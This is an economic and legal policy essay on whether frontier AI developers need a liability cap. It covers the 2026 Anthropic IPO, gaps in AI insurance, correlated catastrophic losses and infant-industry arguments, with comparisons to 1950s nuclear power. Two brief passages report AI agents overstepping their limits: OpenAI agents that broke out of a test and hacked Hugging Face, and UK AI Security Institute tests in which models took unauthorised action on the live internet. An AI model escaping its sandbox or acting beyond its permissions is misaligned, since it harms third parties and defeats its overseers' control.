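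Investors still bought more shares than Anthropic had proposed to sell, and at a higher price. Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, reports that the company had proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would have raised at most about $64 billion, but sold 980 million at $83. The next day the shares closed at just over $97, about 17% above the offer price. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports that the main US share indexes fell to seven-month lows the same day on worries about the outlook for AI.

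Some professional investors advised caution. Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, told Newsweek that the valuation was too high given doubts about Anthropic's competitive position and the size of its market. The fund manager Ken Fisher said investors can often buy a company's shares on better terms long after it goes public. Neither mentions lawsuits or insurance in the remarks Krudy reports.

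The test is less demanding than it looks because of how the prospectus presents its warning. About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus cover risks of every kind. Companies list such risks partly because shareholders can sue over dangers left out of a prospectus, so experienced investors tend to discount the list. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from a close reading that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down.

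Buying shares despite a warning of extinction is also weak evidence of an investor's attitude to liability. Nobody could sue after human extinction, and Anthropic's shareholders would lose no more than anyone else. Liability matters for smaller disasters that could bankrupt a developer but would still leave victims, courts and an economy, such as a computer worm that destroyed $500 billion of data. An investor could have thought hard about extinction without considering a disaster of that kind.

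### Why investors might be willing

At least five explanations fit the record, and each has a different implication for a cap.

Investors may think a catastrophe is unlikely. If they put the chance of a judgment that wipes out Anthropic at 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected loss on $1,000 of shares is 10 cents a year. A cap would then attract almost no extra investment, because it would remove only that small expected loss. It would still leave victims without full compensation if the investors were wrong.

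Investors may also rely on limited liability, which already gives shareholders much of the protection that the nuclear industry sought from a cap. An investor might agree that the worst accidents would be enormous and still invest, because they can lose only the money they put in.

Investors may doubt that courts would make a developer pay, because negligence might be hard to prove. If that is why they are unconcerned about liability, the 2026 record shows how they behave when liability is weak. A single large judgment, or a statute making developers strictly liable, could change their minds.

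Investors may also expect the government to rescue the industry. Several writers have warned of AI bailouts, but after a financial crash rather than a lawsuit. Dayen (2026), in *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble*, argues that life insurers linked to private lenders hold a lot of AI-related debt, and that state guaranty funds would have to pay policyholders if those insurers failed. Sherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, urges policymakers to prepare now to refuse bailouts. A government might feel similar pressure if a lawsuit threatened to close a developer that hospitals, banks and the military depended on.

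However, a rescue usually does more for a company's lenders and customers than for its shareholders. When the US government saved the insurer AIG in 2008, it took almost 80% of the company. Hopes of a rescue would therefore explain cheap loans to AI developers better than they explain the demand for Anthropic's shares. Bessent has ruled out a rescue, but a government may find that promise hard to keep after a disaster.

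Lastly, investors may take the risk seriously and think the likely profits justify it. Anthropic's revenue was $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $4.6 billion in all of 2025. Suppose an investor sees a 10% chance of losing everything and a 90% chance of doubling the money. A $1,000 investment then has an expected value of $1,800, so the investor buys despite the risk.

Investors might even want AI shares because AI threatens their income. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) models households that fear a sudden advance in AI would take away much of what they earn. AI companies would prosper in that event, so their shares work as partial insurance against it, and people pay extra for them. With a 1% yearly chance of such an advance, AI shares in the model cost roughly twice as much as other shares for each dollar of dividends. A higher risk of extinction narrows the gap, since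 dividends would be worthless after extinction.

Chen used AI agents to write nearly all of the paper. It is a theoretical exercise with illustrative numbers, so it can't establish why anyone bought shares in 2026. It does show that a high share price needn't mean investors consider AI safe. But the shares would fail as insurance in the disaster that matters for liability. If a developer's model caused the damage and the judgment bankrupted the company, its shares would pay nothing.

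The same investor can have several of these motives. A pension fund manager might think catastrophe unlikely, doubt that a court would hold the developer liable, and know that the fund can lose only its stake in any case.

### What evidence could separate the explanations

Share prices could help to separate the explanations because each one predicts a reaction to different news.

| If investors are willing mainly because... | ...then prices should react most to |
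|---|---|
| they think catastrophe unlikely | an incident that reveals a serious danger |
| they can lose only their stake | a diversified company moving its AI business into a separate firm, which should raise its shares |
| they doubt courts would hold developers liable | a large judgment, or a new strict liability statute |
| they expect a government rescue | a believable refusal, with bonds falling as well as shares |
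| expected profits outweigh the risk | news about revenue and growth |

The usual method is an event study, in which researchers estimate how a share normally moves with the market and then look for unusual movement around the date of the news. Suppose a share usually falls 1.2% when the market falls 1%. If the market falls 1% on the day of a judgment and the share falls 3%, the unexplained fall is 1.8 percentage points. One company's movement on one day is weak evidence, so researchers average over many companies or events.

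Bessent's refusal on 15 September 2026 is an obvious event to study, but its effect on share prices would be hard to isolate. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares at the time, so a researcher would have to use the share prices of SpaceX, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which also depend on many other things. Amodei had called for a slowdown at the leading labs only three days earlier, and that could have moved prices by itself. Prices respond only to surprises, so if investors never expected an exemption, they would not have reacted to the refusal, whatever they thought about the risk.

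Prediction markets might supply some of the missing evidence. Traders were betting on Anthropic's value before it listed, and Mowshowitz estimates from those markets that the company lost about 4% of its value on news of disappointing third-quarter revenue. A similar estimate for mid-September would be useful.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Pringle reports that Bessent later cited the episode and called it the "responsibility of the OpenAI management". The breach did not stop investors from paying more than the proposed price for Anthropic four months later. But it happened at a different company and caused far less damage than it would take to bankrupt a developer.

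No published study appears to have measured how share prices responded to Bessent's refusal, or how AI incidents change investors' view of liability. Researchers have used event studies for other AI news. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examines major model releases and finds that companies whose shares usually move with AI stocks outperformed others by more around those dates than at other times. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examines a few announcements about AI agents between January and March and finds that share prices fell most sharply at companies whose business the agents threatened. Researchers could apply the same method to court rulings and accidents.

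*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) is the closest study of risk itself. Shen collected 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles on AI risks from 2016 to 2025 and sorted their content into four categories: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. Shen then asked whether shares sensitive to one category of news earn higher average returns, which would suggest that investors demand compensation for that risk.

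Only coverage of misinformation gave a reliable result. Shares that were highly sensitive to it earned about half a percentage point more a month than the least sensitive ones, after adjustment for other known risks. Shen thinks this reflects uncertainty about AI policy rather than misinformation itself, because coverage in that category peaked when governments acted on AI, such as when the European Union passed its AI Act. If so, clearer liability rules might lower the cost of capital for some companies, but a clear rule need not include a cap.

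Malicious use, the category closest to the disasters a cap is meant for, brought no reliable extra return. Investors may not demand a higher return for that risk even if they think such disasters could well happen, because someone who owns shares in 500 companies can absorb the loss of one AI developer. The study has no separate measure of liability, and it ends before SpaceX and Anthropic sold shares to the public.

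### Companies that already have a lot to lose

If Google negligently released a model that caused $100 billion of damage, the victims could collect from its search profits. Alphabet earned $26.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so the judgment would take about a year of profit at that rate.

Large, diversified companies are therefore a stronger test than start-ups of whether investors need a cap. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta each put large existing assets at risk, and they have invested in AI without a cap. Alphabet's capital spending exceeded the cash from its businesses by $9.1 billion in the third quarter, the second quarter in a row with a shortfall. Google had announced plans in the spring to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

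A company's exposure to liability also depends on how it takes part. Amazon can lose its investment in OpenAI if one of OpenAI's models causes a disaster, but as a shareholder it would not normally owe the victims anything. Google's exposure through its own model, Gemini, has no such limit. A company that rents data centres to another developer is probably somewhere in between, since a victim would have to show that the company itself was at fault. Much of Microsoft's and Alphabet's spending is for cloud customers, so the full $500 billion should not count as money invested despite liability for frontier models.

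Shareholders have also had little say over some of this spending. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority at Alphabet. But investors can still sell their shares. Alphabet's stock fell more than 9% in after-hours trading on 28 October, when the company reported revenue and profit below forecasts. Investors evidently paid attention to how the company spends its money, though nothing in the results concerned liability.

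### The utilities and reactor makers of the 1950s

Power companies told Congress in 1957 that they would probably stay out of nuclear energy without a limit on liability, whereas Alphabet and Meta have spent hundreds of billions of dollars without one. Self-interest may partly explain the power companies' position, but they also had much less to gain than Alphabet and Meta.

An American utility in the 1950s usually had a local monopoly, and a state commission set its prices so that it could recover its costs and earn a reasonable return on its investment. If that return was 6%, a utility that spent $100 million could expect about $6 million a year, whether it built a coal plant or a reactor. If the reactor produced very cheap electricity, the commission would eventually pass most of the savings on to customers.

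A nuclear accident could bankrupt a utility, and insurers would not cover the whole loss. If coal offered the same return without that risk, even a very small chance of ruin was a reason to choose coal. Utility shareholders, many of whom held the shares for steady dividends, had no prospect of a large gain to offset the risk. The threat to stay out of nuclear power was therefore believable even if everyone agreed that a serious accident was improbable.

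Reactor makers such as General Electric and Westinghouse were in a position more like Alphabet's, because they could set their own prices and hope for a large new market. They also had big existing businesses that an accident could put at risk. However, both companies sold turbines and generators for coal plants, so they would still have had plenty of work if utilities had kept buying coal plants and never built reactors.

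AI companies face almost the opposite incentives. No regulator limits what they can earn, and the buyers of Anthropic's shares gained 17% on paper in a day. Staying out of AI is also dangerous. Search and related products brought in $63.4 billion of Alphabet's $127.6 billion revenue in the third quarter, and people who ask a rival's chatbot their questions may stop using Google. A company in that position may accept a risk of catastrophic liability because a slow decline seems much more likely if it stays out.

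Even if nuclear power needed a liability cap in 1957, that is little evidence that AI developers need one, because utilities had a safe alternative to nuclear power and a regulated return. For the same reason, the AI boom does not prove that Congress was wrong to cap nuclear liability. It does make the Price-Anderson Act a weaker precedent for an AI cap, since the argument for the Act depended on companies being ready to abandon nuclear power without one.

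### A cap could help without being necessary

A cap is necessary if developers could not raise enough money without it. It is merely helpful if they could raise enough without it but would have to pay more for the money. The infant-industry argument depends on showing that a cap is necessary, or at least that the extra investment from a helpful cap would justify the burden the cap places on the public.

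Suppose a hypothetical developer has a yearly cash flow of $90 billion and faces no risk of a ruinous judgment. If investors want a 5% cash return on the price they pay, they will value it at $1.8 trillion, or 20 times its cash flow. Now suppose they see a 1% chance each year of a judgment that wipes the company out. They will want an extra percentage point of return, or 6% in total, which lowers the company's value to $90 billion divided by 0.06, or $1.5 trillion.

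This company would have to sell about 5.4% of itself to raise $81.3 billion without a cap, and about 4.5% with a cap low enough to remove the risk of ruin. The cap would be worth $300 billion to the owners, but the company would raise the same sum either way. A successful offering at $1.5 trillion is consistent with investors either ignoring the risk or having already deducted $300 billion from the price because of it. The record for 2026 therefore does not show whether investors have priced in the tail risk.

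Money does not currently seem to be the main constraint on the largest developers, though cheaper capital would probably make some additional projects worthwhile. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Mowshowitz calculates from Anthropic's prospectus that the company had raised $141 billion before its share offering and still had $131 billion of it. But Anthropic had also promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, so it will need much more capital, and the cost of that capital will matter.

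The record also leaves out developers who tried to raise money and failed. If a small company wanted to train a powerful biology model and its backers withdrew over the liability, the news would rarely cover it. A cap might help such developers enter the industry even if it made no difference to OpenAI, and a supporter of caps could reasonably ask for evidence about them before anyone dismisses the argument.

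All this investment took place under present law, which mostly requires plaintiffs to prove negligence and does not make developers insure against catastrophe. Investors might behave differently under strict liability with compulsory insurance. Suppose a developer has a 1% yearly chance of causing $1 trillion of damage and must insure against all of it. Even if insurers were willing to sell that much coverage, the premium would have to be at least $10 billion a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%. At that rate, its operating profit would be about $7.4 billion a year, which is less than the premium.

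Anthropic could pass some of the insurance premium on to its customers, and a company growing this fast might still find investors. But investors could no longer treat the worst accidents as a remote possibility that would cost them only their stake, because the company would be paying for the risk every year. A cap on the required insurance might then determine whether a developer could operate at all. Price-Anderson's cap was part of such a scheme. The 2026 fundraising is therefore much better evidence against adding a cap to today's negligence law than against including one in a stricter regime.

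## What insurance do AI developers have, and where does it stop?

OpenAI reportedly had at most $300 million of insurance for AI risks in October 2025. That would cover a fifth of a $1.5 billion settlement, but only 0.3% of a $100 billion judgment. Developers have to pay for losses beyond their insurance themselves. The richest could survive losing many billions, but a trillion-dollar accident would far exceed both their cash and their insurance.

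### The policies a developer can buy

A large company usually buys several liability policies, each for a different kind of claim. Suppose a developer's AI agent releases a computer worm on its own. The worm wipes data at thousands of businesses and shuts down hospital equipment, and some patients die. The developer might turn to four kinds of policy:

| Policy | What it usually covers | What it might pay for after the worm |
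|---|---|---|
| General liability | injuries to other people and damage to their physical property | the patients' deaths, but usually not the lost data |
| Technology errors and omissions | customers' financial losses when a product or service fails | losses at businesses that were the developer's customers |
| Cyber | the costs of a security failure, including claims over exposed data | some of the data losses, depending on the wording |
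| Directors' and officers' | claims against a company's managers, and some shareholder suits | a suit by shareholders after the share price fell |

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) surveys this market in detail. CSIS is a Washington think tank, and the research received funding from Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private verification of AI systems. The paper reproduces an industry analysis of whether eight kinds of corporate insurance policy cover 14 kinds of AI risk. In that analysis, cover is available in only 13 of the 112 combinations and limited in another 9.

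Those numbers overstate the gap, because a company needs only one policy to cover each risk, and a directors' policy isn't meant to cover injuries. The 13 available combinations include injuries and physical damage under general and product liability policies, which matter most after a disaster.

Coverage can still depend heavily on a policy's wording. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a review with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs advised them to check how their cyber and errors-and-omissions policies define "user". If the word means an employee or a contractor, an insurer could argue that it owes nothing for what a rogue agent did.

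Every policy also has a limit, the most the insurer will pay. A developer with a $300 million limit that owes $5 billion must pay the other $4.7 billion itself. In many technology and cyber policies, legal fees count towards the limit, so a defence that costs $50 million leaves $250 million for the victims.

Exclusions are kinds of claim the insurer won't pay at any size, such as those over deliberate wrongdoing or acts of war. Disputes over exclusions can delay payment for years. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion after the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, and its insurers argued that the attack was an act of war. Merck won on appeal in 2023 and the parties settled in January 2024, according to CSIS. An AI developer could face the same argument if a foreign government used its model in an attack.

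A company self-insures when it plans to pay some losses from its own money. It can set aside cash or set up a captive, an insurance company that it owns. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some of their cyber and platform risks since the 2010s. If a developer moves $2 billion into a captive, it has $2 billion less elsewhere, so the total available to victims stays the same unless the captive buys insurance from another company. Even without that, a captive may help victims a little, because managers can't easily spend its money on computing power.

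### What Anthropic disclosed

The most detailed public statement from a developer about its own insurance is in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, about three weeks before the company sold shares to the public. Anthropic said that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). It added that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). Capacity is the money that insurers are willing to put at risk. Expertise is a separate problem because an insurer with plenty of money may still refuse a risk it can't price.

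Prospectuses routinely list risks of every kind, so this warning is weak evidence about what insurers can cover. A large claim that Anthropic has already had to pay is better evidence.

In July 2026 a federal judge approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books it had used to train its models (ABC News, *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books*, 2026). Insurance did not pay the full amount, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). By October 2025 Anthropic was already using its own resources to help fund the settlement. Even with $300 million of applicable cover, the amount OpenAI reportedly had, Anthropic would still have had to pay $1.2 billion, or 80%, itself.

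Anthropic could easily afford this, since the whole settlement came to about 1% of the $131 billion that Mowshowitz calculates it had on hand before its share offering. An insurer may refuse to pay for piracy because it thinks the company knew what it was doing, but that objection wouldn't apply to an accident that injured many people. The shortfall therefore shows that a developer's legal costs can exceed its insurance even without a catastrophe, but not how much cover Anthropic has for accidents.

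Sellers also reports that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities and that its directors' and officers' insurance is getting more expensive. An indemnity is a promise to pay for someone else's loss. If a publisher sued a bank for using text that Claude wrote, Anthropic might have to pay the bank's lawyers and any damages. One adverse copyright ruling could prompt claims from thousands of customers at once, and an uncapped indemnity would not limit the total Anthropic might owe.

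Developers generally make such promises about intellectual property only. For most other failures, their contracts limit what customers can recover. CSIS quotes OpenAI's standard business terms, which limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A hospital that paid $2 million in that time could recover at most that amount under the contract, even if the failure cost it $50 million. This is a private version of a liability cap, but it binds only the customer who agreed to it. An injured patient with no OpenAI contract could still sue for their full loss.

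### How much cover insurers will sell

The $300 million figure for OpenAI comes from an October 2025 Financial Times story. Insurance Journal (2025) notes that another person put the amount significantly lower, but that everyone agreed it fell far short of the multibillion-dollar claims OpenAI might face. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that OpenAI used, said insurers did not yet have enough capacity for AI model providers. Aon earns money by arranging insurance, so it has little reason to understate what is available.

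Insurers reportedly feared enormous jury awards against young technology companies. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds to cover multi-billion-dollar AI lawsuits* reports that OpenAI was considering self-insurance out of the roughly $60 billion it had raised from investors. OpenAI and Anthropic have also reportedly looked into captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. Both have raised far more money since then, but much of it will be spent on computing power and won't be available to compensate anyone.

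Meanwhile, insurers have been seeking permission to cover less. Many American insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, a Verisk subsidiary. The office's exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies took effect on 1 January 2026. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurance groups have filed to adopt AI exclusions. CSIS also cites a report that state regulators approved over 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers.

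Some of the wording is very broad. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. If a shopper slipped on a wet floor, and the shopper's lawyer alleged that a scheduling program with some AI in it had sent the cleaner home early, the insurer could refuse to pay the shop's claim. The effect would be worse for an AI developer, because almost every serious claim against it would involve AI.

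These filings don't mean that insurers have already withdrawn cover. AIG, for instance, has permission to use an AI exclusion but says it has no current plans to do so. Insurers also wrote the exclusions mainly with ordinary businesses in mind, so the exclusions affect developers' customers more than developers. But the trend is toward more exclusions. In July 2026 Verisk confirmed that it was working on further ones for AI agents.

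Many older policies don't mention AI, so they neither explicitly cover AI losses nor exclude them. Insurers call this silent cover. S&P Global reported in February 2026 that traditional underwriters were becoming worried about it as they paid claims for a risk they had not priced. A July 2026 report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) and others, including researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent.

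A company can't rely on cover of this kind until a court has interpreted the policy. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend the company against thousands of claims over social media addiction.

New companies are selling policies specifically for AI. Armilla covers errors, poor performance and regulatory violations, up to $25 million per customer. AIUC offers up to $50 million in coverage and requires customers to pass an audit of their AI agents. Testudo launched a policy in January 2026 for businesses sued over their use of generative AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and pays if a system's accuracy falls below an agreed target.

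Most of these policies are for businesses that use AI. An exception is an addition to AXA XL's cyber policy, which is for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models. It covers tampering with training data, infringement of usage rights and violations of the European Union's AI Act, none of which is mass injury. Even if a frontier developer could buy the $50 million policies, it would need 20 of them to reach $1 billion in coverage.

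### Why catastrophic losses are hard to insure

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, applied them to generative AI in October 2025. It found that generative AI clearly failed three and raised serious problems on five more. CSIS names the size of the largest possible loss and the insurer's lack of information as two of the three failures, but gives the third as the average size of a loss in one place and the frequency of losses in another.

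Both would be hard to estimate for a catastrophe. Insurers price car insurance from millions of past accidents, but no AI model has yet caused a loss big enough to bankrupt a large developer. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in its market in 2025 and found that most answers rested on "views and opinions rather than data".

The losses so far range from the 812 Canadian dollars that a chatbot's mistake cost Air Canada to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books. CSIS treats these as results of the same kind of failure, which seems wrong. The settlement was about piracy, and another example, a $25 million loss at the engineering firm Arup, was a fraud in which criminals used fake video of executives. Chatbot mistakes on their own look much more insurable than that range implies. The difficulty is in insuring accidents that cost $50 billion or more, because insurers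 have no examples of them.

Near misses help insurers only a little. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that AI models took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs. This gives insurers some idea of how often a model might misbehave in similar tests, but not of what an escape in the real world would cost.

Past data also goes out of date quickly. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found that the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use in an attack fell from over two years in 2018 to about ten hours in 2026. An insurer that relied on the 2018 figure would greatly overestimate how long its customers had to fix their software.

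Without good data, reasonable underwriters can disagree greatly about price. One who puts the chance of a $100 billion accident at 1 in 10,000 a year expects an annual loss of $10 million, while one who puts it at 1 in 100 expects $1 billion. A developer may know which estimate is closer because it has tested the model. If an insurer compromises and charges every developer $100 million, those that know their models are safe will decline, leaving the insurer to cover those with the most dangerous models. Economists call this adverse selection, and it can make an insurer withdraw from a market.

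Outside experts can't easily close this knowledge gap, especially when a developer restricts access to its most capable models. Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers were left to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

One model can also cause many losses at once, which would be a problem for insurers even if they knew the odds perfectly. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses that use AI, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer's total payout is predictable, averaging about $100 million a year and very rarely exceeding $135 million.

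Now suppose that all 10,000 businesses use the same model, and there is a 1% chance each year that a defect in it harms every one of them. The insurer's average cost is still $100 million a year, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $10 billion in the other. To be sure of paying, it needs access to about 74 times as much money as before. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting $10 billion at risk, the insurer must collect about $500 million a year on top of expected claims, so its customers would pay six times their expected losses. Many would decide the policy was not worth buying.

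Kalinich has said that insurers can't afford a mistake by one AI provider that turns into "1,000 or 10,000 losses". The developer's own policy might cover only a small part of the total, because its limit applies however many people sue. But an insurer that covers the developer may also cover hundreds of the businesses that use the developer's model, and could have to pay on all those policies at once. It can't spread the risk across many other frontier developers, because only a handful exist.

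The largest possible loss is also unknown. By contrast, before a licensed American rocket launch, the Federal Aviation Administration estimates the maximum probable loss to the public, leaving out accidents with less than a 1 in 10 million chance of happening. The operator must then buy that much insurance, up to $500 million, or otherwise prove that it can pay. SpaceX, which owns xAI, follows this procedure for its rockets. Nobody does a similar calculation for xAI's models, and it would be much harder because a computer worm could spread to almost any connected machine, whereas a rocket can only hit places within its range.

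An insurer can sell a $50 million policy without knowing the maximum possible loss from an AI accident, because it can't lose more than $50 million on that policy. But the uncertainty makes insurers reluctant to sell enough of these policies to cover a disaster. Insurers have handled very large losses before, including about $100 billion in today's money from Hurricane Katrina, but they spread that loss over a huge number of separate property policies and had decades of storm records to help them price those policies. A $1 trillion AI accident would cost ten times as much, and insurers have no comparable records to help them price it. Anthropic's warning about the whole industry is therefore believable for an accident of that size, but less obviously true for a $10 billion one.

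### A gap like that of 1957

The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that concerns about whether AI is insurable would prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". They point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialised market to develop, as one did for cyber insurance.

They are probably right about most everyday losses, such as a chatbot's bad advice or a modest data breach. But cyber insurance took around 20 years to mature, and insurers learned to price it partly from a series of large breaches between 2013 and 2017. Insurers could gain comparable experience with catastrophic AI losses only if catastrophes happened. CSIS argues that AI losses will be more closely linked than cyber losses, because a breach at one company does not automatically spread to others. This overstates the difference, since NotPetya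 spread to many companies at once. If anything, that makes cyber insurance a less reassuring precedent, because it suggests that a market can mature and still struggle with its largest events.

The insurance gap resembles the one nuclear power faced in 1957. Insurers then offered reactor operators $60 million of cover, or roughly $540 million in 2019 dollars, which is more cover than OpenAI reportedly had in 2025. The premise that insurers cannot cover the worst losses therefore seems about as true of frontier AI as it was of nuclear power.

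CSIS writes that for many American businesses, perhaps most, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. Frontier developers are an exception. They buy what insurance they can for ordinary lawsuits, pay for other losses from their own cash, and operate with most of the tail risk uninsured.

AI developers' customers may be more cautious than the developers are. A hospital whose insurer excludes AI claims might decide not to use Claude, and if enough hospitals did the same, Anthropic would lose revenue. This is probably the most plausible way a lack of insurance could slow the industry. But a cap on Anthropic's liability wouldn't reassure the hospital, because patients could still sue the hospital after an accident, and it might recover less from Anthropic than it could today.

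## Is frontier AI an infant industry?

Frontier AI is a young technology, but Mill's exception was for industries that could not yet survive without protection. The leading developers have never had a liability cap, and at least one of them already covers its running costs.

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times its revenue a year earlier (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). The number of businesses paying it more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900 when it filed its prospectus. Anthropic reported a loss of $80 billion for the half-year, but most of that came from revaluing notes that convert into its shares. Excluding that charge and some others, including share-based pay, it made an operating profit of $1.62 billion. Its operations generated $3.9 billion in cash.

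Anthropic has improved roughly as a protected firm should under the infant-industry argument. In the last quarter of 2025, it earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing power. Two quarters later, it earned just over $2. This happened without a liability cap, though changes in prices or demand may explain part of it.

OpenAI looks more like an infant. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but it "remains far off from profitability", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, puts its operating loss for the quarter at $10.9 billion, so it spent about $2 for every dollar it earned. Growth may also have stalled, since EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*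 (2026) reports that annualized revenue was the same as two months before.

A liability cap would have barely reduced that loss, because no court has ordered OpenAI to pay for a catastrophe. If the company fails, it will most likely be because it can't sell enough to pay for its computing power. Anthropic could fail the same way, since Tully reports that Anthropic can't cancel about 70% of its computing contracts by value.

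AI developers have survived without a cap, but they have not yet faced a catastrophe, so their survival shows little, much like that of a steel mill without a tariff before any foreign steel has arrived. A fairer test is whether a developer could pay for the harm it should expect to cause. If Anthropic had a 1% yearly chance of causing $100 billion of damage, the expected cost would be $1 billion a year, which its adjusted profit for six months would cover. If the damage were $1 trillion, the expected cost would be $10 billion a year, more than its current profit. Nobody knows which figure is closer, but if it is the second, the public needs a very good reason to take on that cost.

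### What Bastable's condition would require

Frontier AI almost certainly benefits society by more than its investors can capture. A programmer who pays $20 a month for a model that saves ten hours of work keeps most of the gain. If a researcher uses a model to find a promising drug target and publishes it, patients may benefit without ever paying the developer. Developers also learn from each other's published research and hire each other's staff.

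Under Bastable's condition, the only benefits that count are those that protection would add. Suppose frontier AI gives the public $500 billion a year in benefits beyond what developers can charge for. If a liability cap increased AI activity by 1%, it would add roughly $5 billion a year. If the cap also left the public with $8 billion a year in expected uncompensated losses, it would fail the test. With the same losses, a 3% increase in activity would add roughly $15 billion a year, and the cap would pass.

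A liability cap would probably increase investment in the leading developers only slightly, since they have raised record sums without one. The increase could be larger for companies that investors have turned away, or if a future law made developers strictly liable.

Melitz (2005), in *When and how should infant industries be protected?*, shows that even an industry whose firms learn from each other doesn't always deserve protection. Where it does, and the government can adjust its help freely, the best policy in the model is a subsidy equal to the value of what the industry learns by producing one more unit, so the subsidy ends when the learning ends. The value of a liability cap to a developer depends on how likely that developer is to cause a very large loss, not on how much the industry learns.

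Suppose two developers' work benefits the public equally. Each could pay for a $100 billion accident, but the careful one has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one each year and the reckless one has a 1 in 100 chance. A $10 billion liability cap would reduce the careful developer's expected damages by $9 million a year and the reckless one's by $900 million. The reckless developer would get a hundred times as much help for providing the same benefits. A third developer, whose useful models could never cause a catastrophe, would get no help from the cap.

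A research grant would not have this fault. If Congress wanted more drug discovery, it could pay for researchers' access to models, or promise to buy a successful treatment. Melitz cites the economist Robert Baldwin's similar point that governments should consider policies aimed directly at creating and spreading knowledge.

Grants have their own problems, since officials may choose the wrong projects, companies lobby for the money, and raising it through taxes has costs. A cap needs no money from this year's budget, which probably explains much of its political appeal. But a cap doesn't necessarily replace direct support. Nuclear power has had a cap since 1957, and the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) describes tax credits, loan guarantees and federal funding for new reactor designs as well. One planned reactor in Wyoming could receive up to $1.6 billion.

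### Foreign competition

OpenAI has said it wants laws that help keep the United States in the lead on AI. This reverses the usual infant-industry argument, which was meant for countries that had fallen behind. Mill thought one country's advantage over another often came only from having started sooner, and by OpenAI's account, American developers started sooner.

Still, a lead can disappear, and liability could contribute to that. If an American developer has to pay for accidents and a foreign rival doesn't, the rival can charge less or release models sooner.

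A cap is a poor remedy because, unlike a tariff, it doesn't distinguish between domestic and foreign companies. Illinois's SB 3444 defines a developer as any person or organization that has trained a frontier model, so a Chinese company that met the bill's conditions would get the same immunity as OpenAI. An American cap also wouldn't help much abroad, since a French court hearing a claim over harm in France would probably apply French law.

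The cap would matter most where victims cannot collect from a foreign developer. If a company with no American assets publishes a model that anyone can download, American victims might win in court and collect nothing, while an American competitor would have to pay in full. This puts the American company at a real disadvantage. But American courts could still reach a business that runs the foreign model in the United States, and Congress could make such businesses responsible for the models they choose. That would reduce the disadvantage without reducing anyone's compensation.

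National defence is a separate argument, and Mill treated it as one. He accepted that England's old Navigation Laws, which favoured English ships, had been worth their economic cost because the navy needed sailors. Someone could similarly accept a costly policy because the military needs American AI. The government can meet that need by buying the systems, and it can attach safety requirements to the contract.

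### Untested law

Legal uncertainty makes a better case than foreign competition does. Courts haven't settled whether a model is a product or how careful its developer must be. A company may reasonably hesitate to release a medical model if it can't tell whether a mistake would cost it $10 million or $10 billion. The first developer to fight a case to judgment also creates a spillover, because it pays for a ruling that every later developer can use.

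A cap would settle only the maximum the company in this example could owe. The company would still not know whether the model was a product, whether its tests were adequate, or whether it would have to pay for a patient's purely financial losses. With a $10 billion cap, it could owe anything from nothing to $10 billion. A statute that resolved those questions would remove more of the uncertainty without necessarily reducing what victims receive.

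The uncertainty also works in developers' favour at times, because plaintiffs may give up on claims that a clearer law would support.

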